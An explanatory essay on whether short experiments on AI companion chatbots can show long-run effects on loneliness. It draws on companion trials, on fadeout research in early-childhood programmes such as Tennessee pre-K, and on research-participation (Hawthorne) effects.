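# Why Short Studies of AI Companions May Mislead About Long-Run Safety

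## What short studies of AI companions measure, and what a safety judgment needs

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are built for this, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT is also a companion when someone confides in it. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults, a sample matched to the census, before starting an experiment with them. Of these adults, 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support at least once in the previous twelve months; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General assistants appear to account for most companion use, since 68% turned to general-purpose systems and only 5% to a product designed for companionship.

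American figures look similar. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. It also cites platform reports that put emotional support at only about 3% of all interactions with systems like ChatGPT and Claude. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of interactions. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of companion use as high as 70% among US teenagers.

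Many people who use AI companions will keep talking to them for months or years. A safety judgment has to cover whether use over that whole period leaves people better or worse off, and which people. Yet most experiments last between fifteen minutes and four weeks. Even a well-run short experiment can miss harms that build slowly or benefits that take time to appear, and it can cause alarm about a problem that would have passed.

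### How a trial arrives at a number

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to a treated group, which gets the intervention, or a control group, which does not. This makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the intervention is the likely cause. Researchers use the control group to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the treated group without the intervention.

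*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students. Loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without the app, as one would expect of students settling in, but it fell more steeply among those with it. Anyone who had followed only the app's users would have credited the app with the whole fall.

Loneliness trials usually use the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire with several versions. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, used the full version. Participants rated 20 statements, such as "I am no longer close to anyone", from 0 (never feel this way) to 3 (often feel this way), for a total score between 0 and 60. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used an eight-item version with scores from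 1 to 4. Other trials use three items and a 100-point scale. A four-point drop is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scale was used and how widely people's scores vary on it.

Researchers get round this by dividing the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread between people:

effect size = (treated average − control average) ÷ SD

At the start of Fang and colleagues' trial, the average score was 2.22 and the SD was 0.77, so a gap of 0.1 points between two groups would be an effect of 0.13 SD. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 30, the same effect would be about four points. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.13 SD moves the average treated person to roughly the 55th percentile of the control group, and 0.5 SD moves them to the 69th. Some papers also report before-and-after changes in the same units, but such a change doesn't account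 for how people would have changed without the treatment.

Timing matters as much as size. A post-test measures outcomes when the intervention ends, and a follow-up measures them some time later. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did both in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They blocked ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, then surveyed everyone at the end of the two weeks and again two weeks later, when they could use AI as before. Guingrich and Graziano also went back to their participants after four weeks, but to see whether they were still using the chatbot.

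### The leading positive result

The most cited evidence that companions help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2024 working paper by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues. The *Journal of Consumer Research* published it under the same title in 2026. The numbers below come from the working paper.

In an observational comparison of App Store reviews, 19.5% of Replika reviews mentioned loneliness, against 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.73 stars, against 3.96 for those that didn't. This shows that some people use Replika because they are lonely, and that they like it. It can't show that the app made them less lonely, and people who gave up on it may never have written a review.

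The first experiment lasted fifteen minutes. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people online and assigned them to chat with a chatbot, chat with a chatbot posing as a human, chat with another participant, watch YouTube, or do nothing. After exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks, 227 remained in the analysis. Loneliness on the 100-point scale fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the human. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing.

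The YouTube group's score fell from 31.9 to 28.8, a change that was not statistically significant. The chatbot group's score fell 3.7 points more, but the reported test statistics imply a standard error of about 2.4 points on that difference, so chance could plausibly explain it. This makes the researchers' conclusion that the chatbot outperformed YouTube less certain than it sounds.

Two larger single-session experiments put the basic effect on firmer ground. In one, 1,381 people spent fifteen minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on the same language model:

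- a caring companion, after which loneliness fell by 8.7 points;
- a general assistant with instructions to stay unemotional, after which it fell by 2.1;
- a limited bot that handled only arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar, after which it rose by 0.5.

The companion's advantage was 0.50 SD over the limited bot and 0.38 SD over the assistant. Its users also felt far more "heard", scoring 71 out of 100 against 25 for the assistant, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the reduction in loneliness. The gap over the limited bot probably overstates the companion's benefit a little, since people don't usually spend 15 minutes with a program that declines most requests. Asking about loneliness beforehand might have revealed the study's purpose to participants, so in the other experiment, with 713 people, the researchers asked only afterwards. The companion group was still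 less lonely than the limited-bot group, by 0.40 SD.

The week-long study is the most relevant to lasting effects. One group chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes a day for seven days and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. A control group only rated their loneliness, once a day. In the chat group, 314 people finished the study, as did 362 in the control group. Loneliness fell after chats on all seven days, from an average of 36.6 before to 30.7 after. Scores after the chat were significantly lower than the control group's on four of the seven days.

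The control group, which didn't talk to any chatbot, also became less lonely, by about 1.4 points a day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring.

Judging by the published averages, little or none of the relief seems to have carried over to the next day. The chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before their chats. The control group averaged 37.1 on day two, 35.0 on day three and 33.1 on day five. The comparison is rough, because the 36.6 includes the first day, before anyone had chatted. Still, people seem to have come back to the chatbot each day about as lonely as people who had never used it. The phrase in the journal version's abstract, "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", is a fair description.

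The control group's task took 1.4 minutes a day and the chatbot group's took almost twenty, so any pleasant activity of that length might have produced some of the effect. The journal version adds evidence against this explanation, since the chatbot also outperformed journaling, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a seminar De Freitas gave. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23% against 14%), although the results held up when the researchers included the dropouts. Nobody measured loneliness after the week ended, and De Freitas and colleagues call the effect of much longer use an open question.

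### From a session to a month to years

Other teams have since run longer trials with other comparisons. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied students in their first semester of university; their abstract appears in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI tool every day. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) *Fortune* report, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

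| Experiment | Length | Participants | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Freitas and colleagues, single sessions | 15 minutes | 227; 1,381; 713 | Other activities; less caring chatbots |
| De Freitas and colleagues, week-long study | 7 days | 676 finished | Answering loneliness questions only |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | 296 | Texting a human peer; a brief journal entry |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI | 625 | One day without AI |
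| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | 183 | Word games |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | 981 | Nine kinds of chatbot use; no group without a chatbot |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | 12,365 | Carrying on as usual |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,028 and 1,506 | Chatbots that seek a relationship more or less strongly; a single conversation |

The results are mixed. For example, Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect on social health, while Fréget and colleagues found that loneliness rose. In at least one longer comparison, described in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, people who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than a group with ordinary student support.

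Participants in these trials spend little time with the AI. Seven chats of fifteen minutes come to under two hours. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. Zhao and colleagues recruited people who already used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day, which comes to about 90 hours over a year.

Three claims about AI companions and loneliness are easy to confuse. The first, that talking to a caring chatbot makes people feel less lonely straight afterwards, is well supported. The second is that a month of daily use leaves people less lonely than they would otherwise have been. To test it, researchers need to measure loneliness at an ordinary moment, away from the chat, and compare users with a sensible control group. The third is about years of voluntary use, and it needs further evidence because people who choose a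 companion and keep using it differ from people who are paid to try one. Surveys provide some of that evidence. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* covers more than 2,000 adults over twelve months. But those adults chose how much to use chatbots, and lonely people may simply use them more.

### Three long-run questions

"Is long-term use safe?" bundles together three questions that could have different answers.

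For people who keep using a companion, a safety judgment needs to compare someone in, say, the third year of use with the same person in a life without it. Trials cover only the first weeks of use, and mostly among newcomers. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Whether someone chose the chatbot may matter too. The main finding of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), given in its title, comes from a laboratory comparison of AI with a human stranger. If that finding holds outside the laboratory, trials that assign people to a chatbot could understate the benefit to those who seek one out.

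Another question is what happens after use stops, when the effect could differ in direction as well as size. A person might feel well supported for two years and then find, when the service closes, that old friends have drifted away. Someone else might have practised difficult conversations with the chatbot and keep the confidence. Users do not always decide when to stop. Sasin mentions apps that removed erotic roleplay, after which users may feel they have lost a companion. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is the closest to this question, and they point out that trials which introduce people to AI can only study new adopters. But their experiment used a two-week break with a known end date, which is milder than losing a companion for good.

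Finally, studies miss people who would never join one or never finish it. Fang and colleagues did not enrol anyone under 18, as AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* notes. Zhao and colleagues left out anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week. Long surveys also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 answered, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. The other 743 may have moved on happily or may have been doing badly.

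These missing people matter for safety even if there are few of them, because serious harm may fall on very few users. If one user in fifty became lonelier by one SD and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by 0.02 SD, far less than any effect in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments.

### What short-term relief is worth

Relief after a conversation is valuable whatever the long-term effects turn out to be. Shi and colleagues point out that distress often occurs late at night or during working hours, when friends and therapists are asleep or busy. The realistic alternative to the chatbot may then be doing nothing, and loneliness rose among participants who did nothing. De Freitas, in an essay of his own, accepts that it is reasonable to fear people will withdraw from human contact, but argues that any debate about the long term should also count the relief. Nancy Berlinger,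 a bioethicist whom Osmonbekov quotes, thinks a chatbot is "not nothing," even though it cannot replace the richness of human relationships.

The value of the relief from loneliness that a chat brings depends partly on how long it lasts, which De Freitas and colleagues did not measure. They recorded loneliness just after each chat and again before the next day's. Most of the relief seems to have faded between those two points, but it could have lasted ten minutes or a whole evening. A daily six-point drop in loneliness on a 100-point scale would be a real benefit over a year, even if the person's underlying loneliness never changed, provided the chats did no harm in other ways. If they replaced phone calls to friends, the net benefit would be smaller.

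## How gains from early-childhood programmes fade, reverse or reappear

Trials of AI companions rarely measure people again after the last chat. Studies of early-childhood programmes often follow the same children for years, and they usually find that the benefits shrink after the programme ends. In a large trial in Tennessee, the early benefit turned into a loss. In a few other studies, the treated children did better as adults even though their early test-score gains had gone.

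Researchers use "fadeout" to mean the narrowing of the gap between the treated and control groups after an intervention ends. The persistence rate is the share of the post-test effect that remains at follow-up. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a programme whose pupils score 0.30 SD higher in maths than the control group when it ends and 0.10 SD higher a year later, a persistence rate of 33%. Both groups usually keep learning, and the gap narrows because the control group learns faster, so fadeout need not mean that the treated children have forgotten anything.

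### How much is left after a year or two

*Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, *Psychological Bulletin*, 2024) pooled 86 randomised trials of educational programmes, with 56,662 participants between infancy and adolescence. The meta-analysis covers 450 outcomes measured at the end of the programme and at least once afterwards. For cognitive skills, such as reading and maths, the persistence rate was 45% at six to twelve months and 18% at one to two years, as Christodoulou, Mesite and Hickey report in *Timing Matters* (2025). Hart and colleagues found that the rate for social-emotional skills, such as self-control and getting on with others, was about the same in the first year and, if anything, lower in the second, although many researchers had expected these skills to last better.

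At these rates, a programme that raised cognitive scores by 0.20 SD would leave a gain of 0.09 SD (0.45 × 0.20) after six to twelve months and 0.036 SD (0.18 × 0.20) after one to two years. The average treated child would fall from the 58th percentile of the control group to the 54th and then the 51st.

That is too gloomy, at least for the first year. The persistence rates are slopes from a regression, which fits a line through the pairs of post-test and follow-up effects, and the line does not pass through zero. Watts and colleagues, who worked with the same collection of trials, estimated it for six to twelve months as

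follow-up effect = 0.06 + 0.46 × post-test effect

with both effects in SD. A gain of 0.20 SD then becomes about 0.15, not 0.09. A gain of 0.30 becomes about 0.20, which is close to what the trials recorded: their average effect was 0.30 SD at post-test and 0.21 SD at six to twelve months. The extra 0.06 matters most for small effects. An effect of 0.15 SD keeps 86% of its size on this formula and one of 0.60 SD keeps 56%. Watts and colleagues think the intercept may reflect benefits that arrive by routes the post-test did not measure. It may also reflect oddities of particular studies, in which case nobody should count on it elsewhere.

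The average effect at one to two years was 0.07 SD, but it rests on far fewer outcomes, and Watts and colleagues consider the persistence estimates for that period less robust. In *Using experimental variation*, Hart, Botvin and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 40% of the cognitive gains from Head Start, a US preschool programme, remained after one year and 30% after two. At 30%, a gain of 0.20 SD shrinks to 0.06 rather than 0.036, which is small either way. The averages rise again at later follow-ups, to 0.14 SD after more than four years, but this is probably not a recovery, because the trials with later follow-ups had larger effects to begin with.

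Gilbert and Himmelsbach (2026), in *Why Fadeout is (Probably) Worse Than We Think*, argue that slopes like these are probably too high. Suppose that, by the luck of the draw, the treated group in a small trial has a few more able children than the control group. The trial will overstate the effect at post-test. Able children tend to stay able, so it will overstate the effect at follow-up too. Across many trials this shared error makes large early effects go with large later ones, even where the true effects have faded. Ordinary noise in the post-test effects pulls the slope the other way, towards zero. If the noise is equally large at both dates, their formula for the net error simplifies to

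error in the slope = (ρ − β) × λ

where β is the true slope, ρ is the correlation between a person's scores at the two dates, and λ is the share of the variation in post-test effects that comes from noise. Their simulation uses trials of 100 people, a true slope of 0.5 and true effects that vary with an SD of 0.25, which makes λ about 0.39. With a ρ of 0.8, researchers would estimate a slope of about 0.62. With a ρ of 0.5, the two errors cancel. Gilbert and Himmelsbach cite an average ρ of 0.51 in one set of behavioural trials and values from 0.34 to 0.80 in another, so the inflation could be negligible or serious. They judge that true persistence is probably lower than the published estimates.

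A follow-up can also come too early to show that a gain will fade. *Do the Effects of a Preschool Language Intervention Last* (Hagen, Rogde and colleagues, 2025) reports on 301 children in Norway with limited vocabularies, about half of whom had received a 30-week language programme. The effect on spoken language was 0.84 SD straight after the programme and still moderate to strong seven months later. Four years later it had gone. The groups differed by −0.02 SD in listening comprehension, −0.11 in vocabulary and 0.11 in reading comprehension, all within the range of chance. The researchers had to switch to tests for older children, which makes the comparison over time less exact, but anyone who had stopped at seven months would have reported a large and lasting benefit.

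Some effects last. Watts and colleagues counted 199 post-test effects above 0.20 SD, of which 37 had not shrunk a year later. Programmes against adolescent substance use had an average effect of 0.15 SD at the end and 0.16 SD at follow-up. *Sustained improvements by behavioural parent training for children with attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder* reports that most effects of this training lasted.

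Nobody can reliably tell in advance which effects will last. Watts and colleagues tested whether persistence could be predicted from the programme's length, the children's age, whether parents took part, which skills it targeted and several other features. These added very little to the prediction once they knew the size of the post-test effect. In the first year, effects seemed to persist better for programmes for older children than for early-childhood programmes, with a slope of 0.56 against 0.33. But the researchers ran a dozen such comparisons, and this difference would not survive a strict correction for multiple comparisons. In the second year, the difference was in the opposite direction.

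The size of the post-test effect was also the main predictor of the later effect within a single programme. *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs* (Watts, Botvin and colleagues, 2026) combined four trials of Building Blocks, a preschool maths curriculum, in Boston, Buffalo, New York City, San Diego and Tennessee. The trials had grouped similar schools into blocks and randomised within each block. The paper treated 41 of these blocks, with 3,381 children, as separate small experiments. The average effect fell from 0.26 SD at the end-of-preschool post-test to 0.10 SD a year later. Across the blocks, a regression of the later effect on the post-test effect had a slope of 0.40 and an intercept close to zero.

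Fadeout here was roughly proportional to the initial effect. The predicted effect a year later was 0.20 SD for a block that started at 0.50 SD, and 0.08 SD for one that started at 0.20 SD. If every block had lost 0.30 SD, the second would have ended up at −0.10 SD. These predictions are uncertain, though, because the average block had only 77 children at post-test and the typical standard error, 0.21 SD, was nearly as large as the average effect. The shared error that Gilbert and Himmelsbach describe could therefore account for part of the slope relating later effects to initial ones. When Watts and colleagues adjusted for the blocks coming from only five sites, the slope was no longer statistically significant.

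### Why the gap closes

Some apparent fadeout could come from how effects are measured. Researchers often use a different test at follow-up, scores may spread out as children get older, and the children who drop out of a study may be those who gained most. Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the mechanisms of intervention effect fade-out*, tested such explanations on 677 effects from 42 studies of school programmes for pupils at risk of falling behind. Dietrichson's *Explaining Fade-Out and Persistence of Intervention Effects* describes some of the checks, such as whether effects still fade when the same children take both tests or when the test questions are identical. About half of the average effect had faded by follow-up, and measurement problems explained only a small part of that loss.

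If treated children forgot what they had learned, their scores on identical questions would fall. Dietrichson and colleagues found evidence against this. The treated children kept improving, but more slowly than the control children.

Spillover would narrow the gap by making the control group do better than it would have done without the programme. Treated children might help their classmates, or teachers might use what they learned from the programme with everyone. Fadeout would then be partly good news. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) cite a 2015 test by John Protzko, who looked separately at treated and control children after programmes that had raised IQ. IQ scores compare a child with others of the same age and are normally quite stable, so spillover should have raised the control group's scores. They did not rise, while the treated group's fell. This fits with the absence of forgetting,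 because a child who learns more slowly than others of the same age loses IQ points without losing any knowledge. Bailey and colleagues conclude that spillover is possible but probably not a major cause of fadeout.

Later schooling is a more popular explanation. If kindergarten teachers repeat what the treated children already know, those children learn little new, and better schools should preserve the gains. Bailey and colleagues report mixed evidence. Johnson and Jackson found in 2019 that the effects of Head Start lasted longer for children who went on to better-funded schools. But when Pedro Carneiro and colleagues randomly assigned pupils to classrooms in each year of elementary school, the benefit of a good teacher faded just as much for pupils who had another good teacher the following year. A meta-analysis by Bailey's own team also found no general advantage from better schooling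 afterwards.

A good later school may speed up fadeout, because it helps the control children too. In the Building Blocks trials, Watts and colleagues found that effects faded faster where control children learned more maths in the following year. Only the post-test effect was a stronger predictor. Some of this association may come from how the measures are calculated. Both use the control group's follow-up score, so a score that was high by chance would make the control children seem to have learned more and the programme seem less effective.

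If benefits fade simply because control children catch up by learning the same skills, they should also fade faster for skills that almost every child soon masters, such as naming letters, than for open-ended ones, such as vocabulary. *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts* (Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds, mostly in reading and language, and found no such difference. In some versions of the analysis, benefits persisted slightly better for the quickly mastered skills. Control children's scores do catch up, but these results don't support the simplest explanation of why.

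Dietrichson and colleagues are left with two possible explanations for why the gains fade. Treated children may be unable to build on what they learned, or parents and schools may give less support to a child who seems to be doing well. For example, a father might stop reading to a daughter who is ahead of her class, or a teacher might give the extra help to someone else. The second explanation is more worrying because the lost support could outweigh the original gain. There isn't enough evidence from existing studies to distinguish between the two explanations.

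Bailey and colleagues argue that catch-up by the control group is not a good outcome, even though the children who missed the programme are no longer behind the treated children. The treated children are now where they would have been without the programme, and if it was meant to help poor children catch up with richer ones, both groups are still behind.

### Tennessee: early gains, later losses

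Tennessee's Voluntary Pre-K programme offers four-year-olds five and a half hours of preschool a day, five days a week. In 2009–10 and 2010–11, some sites had more applicants than places, which allowed researchers at Vanderbilt University to randomly assign children from low-income families to an offer of a place or to a waiting list. Their analysis of the trial covers 2,990 children.

*Effects of the Tennessee Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior*, which covers the years up to third grade (age eight or nine), describes a closer study of 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to extra testing. At the end of the pre-K year, children who had attended the programme scored higher on a set of achievement tests than those who had not. The gains were largest for children who had started with the lowest scores and for those whose first language was not English.

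The control children caught up with the pre-K group during kindergarten and generally did better from then on, according to the report's abstract, which appears in the John Locke Foundation's *Study preschool has adverse effects on academic achievement* (2018). The whole randomised sample took the state's tests in third grade, and the pre-K group scored lower on those too.

By the end of sixth grade, when the children were eleven or twelve, the pre-K group was further behind academically than it had been in third grade, according to The Hechinger Report's *A state funded pre k program led to significantly negative effects*. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) also used school records to compare behaviour. The pre-K group had more disciplinary infractions, poorer attendance and more referrals to special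 education, but the groups did not differ in how many children repeated a year.

Critics can fairly object that the early sample included only 36% of the randomised children, and that their parents had chosen to take part. If the parents who agreed differed between the pre-K and control groups, or if different kinds of families dropped out, randomisation no longer guarantees a fair comparison. This objection applies to the early gains but not to the later losses, which come from state records on the full randomised sample and did not depend on parents agreeing to extra tests. Some attrition is still possible, because families who leave the state's public schools can disappear from those records. The late harm is therefore better established than the reversal, since if the early gains were spurious, the programme may have been harmful or useless from the start.

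Another objection is that many children in the control group also attended preschool. About a third went to Head Start, a private preschool or both, according to Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*. The trial therefore compares state pre-K with the mixture of care that families found when they did not get a place, which could easily hide a benefit of preschool over no preschool. It could produce a negative result only if the alternatives were better for these children than the state programme, and in that case the programme still left them worse off than they would have been without it. The comparison with those alternatives is also the relevant one for a parent deciding whether to accept a place.

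The trial covered two intakes at oversubscribed sites in one state, Tennessee, where a 2016 law has since required districts to use research-based curricula. According to an erratum, Durkin and colleagues had also reversed the coding of the treatment variable in some regressions in the supplementary material. These points limit how widely the main finding applies, but they don't overturn it. Such reversals are not typical. Across the trials that Watts and colleagues pooled, the average effect one to two years later was small but still positive.

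No one knows why it happened, either. A loss of support from parents or schools could in principle have caused it, but the trial was not designed to test that. The trial does establish that the post-test results showed no sign of it. A report written at the end of the pre-K year would have described a success, with the biggest gains for the children who most needed them.

### Benefits that appear in adulthood

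The Perry Preschool Project, which ran in Ypsilanti, Michigan, from 1962 to 1967, is the best-known case of benefits reappearing after early gains faded. *Persistence and Fadeout in the Impacts of Child and Adolescent Interventions* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the treated children were ahead by about 0.75 SD in IQ at age five. Within a few years that advantage had almost disappeared. As adults, though, participants earned more, were more likely to have a job and committed fewer crimes.

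The treated children also did better on achievement tests, which measure what pupils have learned, and this advantage lasted through childhood and adolescence. A researcher who looked only at IQ would have missed it. Bailey and colleagues therefore call the usual account, in which the benefits vanished and then returned, an oversimplification. Even so, the test scores and behaviour measured in childhood leave much of the adult effects unexplained. Some economists call whatever explains the rest "social policy dark matter."

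Boston's preschool lottery is a clearer example of a late-emerging effect, one that appears at a later measurement after being absent or vanishing earlier. Children who received a year of preschool through the lottery did not differ from the other applicants in elementary-school test scores or special-education placement, but they went further in education as adults. Gray-Lobe and colleagues published these results in 2023, and Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025) summarise them in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*.

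Famous cases attract attention because they are surprising, and some of the older ones rest on small samples. So Hart and colleagues searched for every randomised trial of children's programmes that had measured both skills at the end of the programme and outcomes in adulthood. They found 29 programmes in 25 studies. The gains in skills faded considerably over the first two years, but the programmes still improved adult outcomes by an average of about 0.04 SD. Their model predicts that another programme of the same sort would have an effect between 0.00 and 0.09 SD.

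An effect of 0.04 SD would move the average person from the 50th percentile to between the 51st and the 52nd. That can still be worth paying for if it includes higher earnings over a working life. The estimate was 0.11 SD in an earlier conference abstract. Even the lower figure may overstate the effect of childhood programmes in general, because follow-ups into adulthood are rare and expensive, and researchers are more likely to get funding for one when they have reason to be hopeful.

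The adult effects were about as large as the skill effects that remained after two years. This suggests that in many programmes a small benefit may have persisted throughout, and that individual trials reporting "no significant difference at follow-up" may have been too small to detect it. Boston's lottery is harder to explain this way if the elementary-school differences really were zero.

Bailey and colleagues suggest other routes. Phonics lessons might give a child a liking for books that outlasts any lead in phonics, or a programme might improve behaviour that no test measures. They think effects spread through many parts of a child's life, so larger and broader early effects should be more likely to lead to later ones. The evidence for this is thin so far. Across the 29 programmes, larger effects on skills were only weakly associated with larger effects in adulthood, and not in every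 analysis. In the Building Blocks trials, an early effect on skills other than maths did not help the maths gains to last.

### How much of this applies to AI companions

Preschool ends for everyone on a known date, while people can go on using an AI companion for years. A persistence rate describes how much of an effect remains after people stop. For those who continue, the effect depends on whether the chats keep working, which depends partly on how much users habituate to them. If a companion trial measures everyone again after six months, its average will combine people who stopped with people who continued.

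Bailey and colleagues consider the objection that the effects of education should not be expected to last, since people who stop exercising regain weight. They reply that educators have always promised lasting skills. The comparison with exercise suits companions well, because in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long study, most of the relief had gone by the next day's chat. Exercise is still worthwhile for people who keep it up, and a companion might be too.

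Gains from early-childhood programmes faded much faster than correlational evidence had implied. Children who are ahead in maths early on tend to stay ahead, which was good correlational evidence for the view, held by many education researchers, that early skills help people acquire later ones. Some hopes for companions rest on similar reasoning, especially the hope that practising difficult conversations with a chatbot builds lasting confidence. If a survey found that confident chatbot users also had more friends a year later, it would be a poor basis for predicting what happens when someone is given a chatbot.

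Children's reading and arithmetic skills improve steeply whether or not they attend a programme, and the gap between attenders and non-attenders closes as they improve, whereas an adult's loneliness rises and falls with events such as a move, a bereavement or a new job. The closest evidence comes from mental health programmes for children and teenagers. In Watts and colleagues' collection, the nine programmes that targeted psychological wellbeing had an average effect of 0.12 SD at the end and 0.05 SD six to twelve months later. *Components Related to Long-Term Effects in the Intra- and Interpersonal Domains* describes a review of school resilience programmes whose effects on anxiety and depressive symptoms disappeared over time.

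*How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* follows up a preschool programme called REDI, whose literacy gains faded but whose social and emotional benefits lasted to the end of elementary school. None of these programmes was for lonely adults, so the 45% figure should not be applied to a companion trial, and there is no better figure to use. It seems safer to borrow only the ranking of which outcomes are more likely. When someone stops using a companion, a benefit will most likely shrink. It is less likely to last in full, and a reversal is possible but needs separate evidence.

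Harms may fade too, which matters for studies such as Fréget and colleagues', in which loneliness rose over four weeks. In the Building Blocks trials, ten of the 41 blocks had a negative effect at the end of preschool, and Watts and colleagues found that these effects also tended to move towards zero. This evidence is weak because some of the ten were probably negative only by chance, and chance results move back towards the average without any real recovery. Still, anyone who discounts an early benefit because it may not last should discount an early harm too.

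The most useful lesson from early-childhood research is to pay attention to the control group. People often turn to an AI companion at a low point, and many would have become less lonely without it. The control groups improved in both the Flourish trial and De Freitas and colleagues' week-long study. A companion could speed up this recovery, or it could make loneliness bearable enough that people put off doing anything about it. The invented scores below, on a 100-point loneliness scale, illustrate both possibilities.

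| | Start | One month | Six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 60 | 54 | 40 |
| Chatbot speeds up recovery | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| Chatbot relieves loneliness but stalls recovery | 60 | 48 | 46 |

At one month, both kinds of chatbot user are six points less lonely than the control group, so a one-month trial could not distinguish them. At six months, the first kind no longer has an advantage, although they benefited from an easier few months. The second kind is now six points lonelier than the control group, even though they could truthfully say they are much less lonely than when they started.

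## Being observed, paid and reminded

The control group in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long study became a little less lonely without using a chatbot, perhaps because taking part helped. If so, a trial could credit a chatbot with an effect that came from the questionnaires, the reminders or the researchers, none of which ordinary users get. This is usually called the Hawthorne effect, where people behave differently because someone is studying them.

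### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

Between 1924 and 1927, Western Electric and the US National Research Council tested whether better lighting made workers more productive at the Hawthorne works, Western Electric's telephone-equipment factory near Chicago. In the textbook version, output rose every time the experimenters changed the lights, even when they dimmed them, because the workers were responding to the attention. Nobody had formally analysed the data, and most scholars thought they no longer existed, until Levitt and List (2011) tracked them down. Their paper, *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, concluded that the remarkable patterns in the familiar accounts were "entirely fictional".

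In a 2009 working paper, Levitt and List report that the experimenters always changed the lights on a Monday, because staff could alter the fittings on Sundays, when the factory was closed. Output jumped on those Mondays, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when nobody had touched the lights. Output also fell when the experiments paused for the summer of 1926. Losing the researchers' attention may not explain that drop, because output also fell in two other workrooms where the experiments had ended the year before.

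Some weaker signs of an effect remain. Output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before them, but the difference disappears when Levitt and List compare days within the same room and month. Workers also responded more to changes in electric light, which the experimenters controlled, than to changes in daylight. But a typical change in electric light moved output by less than 1%. The study that gave the Hawthorne effect its name is therefore poor evidence that the effect exists.

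*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure how being studied changes people's behaviour. All but one were in health research, and 12 had at least some statistically significant evidence of an effect. The 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave a pooled odds ratio of 1.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.30. If half of a group would normally attend a screening test, an odds ratio of 1.17 means about 54% would attend when researchers were studying them. The five randomised trials among the 14 gave an odds ratio of only 1.06, which would mean about 51.5% attending, and chance could explain that difference.

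These averages combine very different things, from filling in a questionnaire to having a researcher in the room, and McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is "no single Hawthorne effect". In a companion article, *Research participation effects*, McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) proposed the broader term used in the title. Four such effects matter for trials of AI companions: being watched, receiving attention from the study team, answering the same questions repeatedly, and guessing what the researchers expect. A control group removes some of these effects much better than others.

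### Being watched and looked after

People can behave quite differently when they know they are being watched. In one study that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed, intensive-care staff used antiseptic hand rub on 29% of the occasions that called for it when a nurse observed them secretly, and on 45% when they knew they were being observed. In another, patients reported 13% better care when researchers sat in on consultations, but the improvement disappeared after ten to fifteen consultations. If that is typical, observation will distort the results of a study that lasts a few days more than those of one that lasts a year.

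When researchers watch the chatbot and control groups equally closely, any general effect of being watched on their behavior should cancel out. But people who know that a researcher may read their conversations might not confide in the chatbot, and comparing them with a control group can't show what they would have said in private. Guingrich and Graziano therefore waited until the end of their trial to ask for permission to see people's chats with Replika. They also asked participants not to tell the chatbot anything sensitive or identifying, which was sensible but discouraged some of the confiding that people use companions for.

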